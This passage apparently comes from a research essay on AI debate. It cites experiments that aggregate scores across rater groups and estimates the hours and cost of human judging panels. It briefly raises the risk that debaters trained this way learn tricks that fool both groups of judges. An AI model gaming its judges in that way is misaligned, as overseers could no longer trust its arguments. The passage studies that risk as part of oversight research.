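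The closest experiments come from outside debate. Chakraborty and colleagues trained chatbots on the lowest score across groups of simulated raters, and Bakker and colleagues used several aggregation rules to choose among draft statements. The models didn't face an opponent in either case, so we can't tell from these experiments whether debaters rewarded in this way would find better arguments, become vaguer or learn tricks that work on both groups.

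Running the experiment with people would be expensive but feasible. A session in Rahman and colleagues' study took about 11 minutes, so a panel of 100 would need about 18 hours of judging for each debate. Training on thousands of debates would cost far too much, so the designer would still need AI stand-ins for that, despite their faults. Ranking existing debaters is more practical. Comparing two over 50 debates would take around 920 hours of judging, or about £15,500 at the average rate that Carro and colleagues paid people to read a debate.
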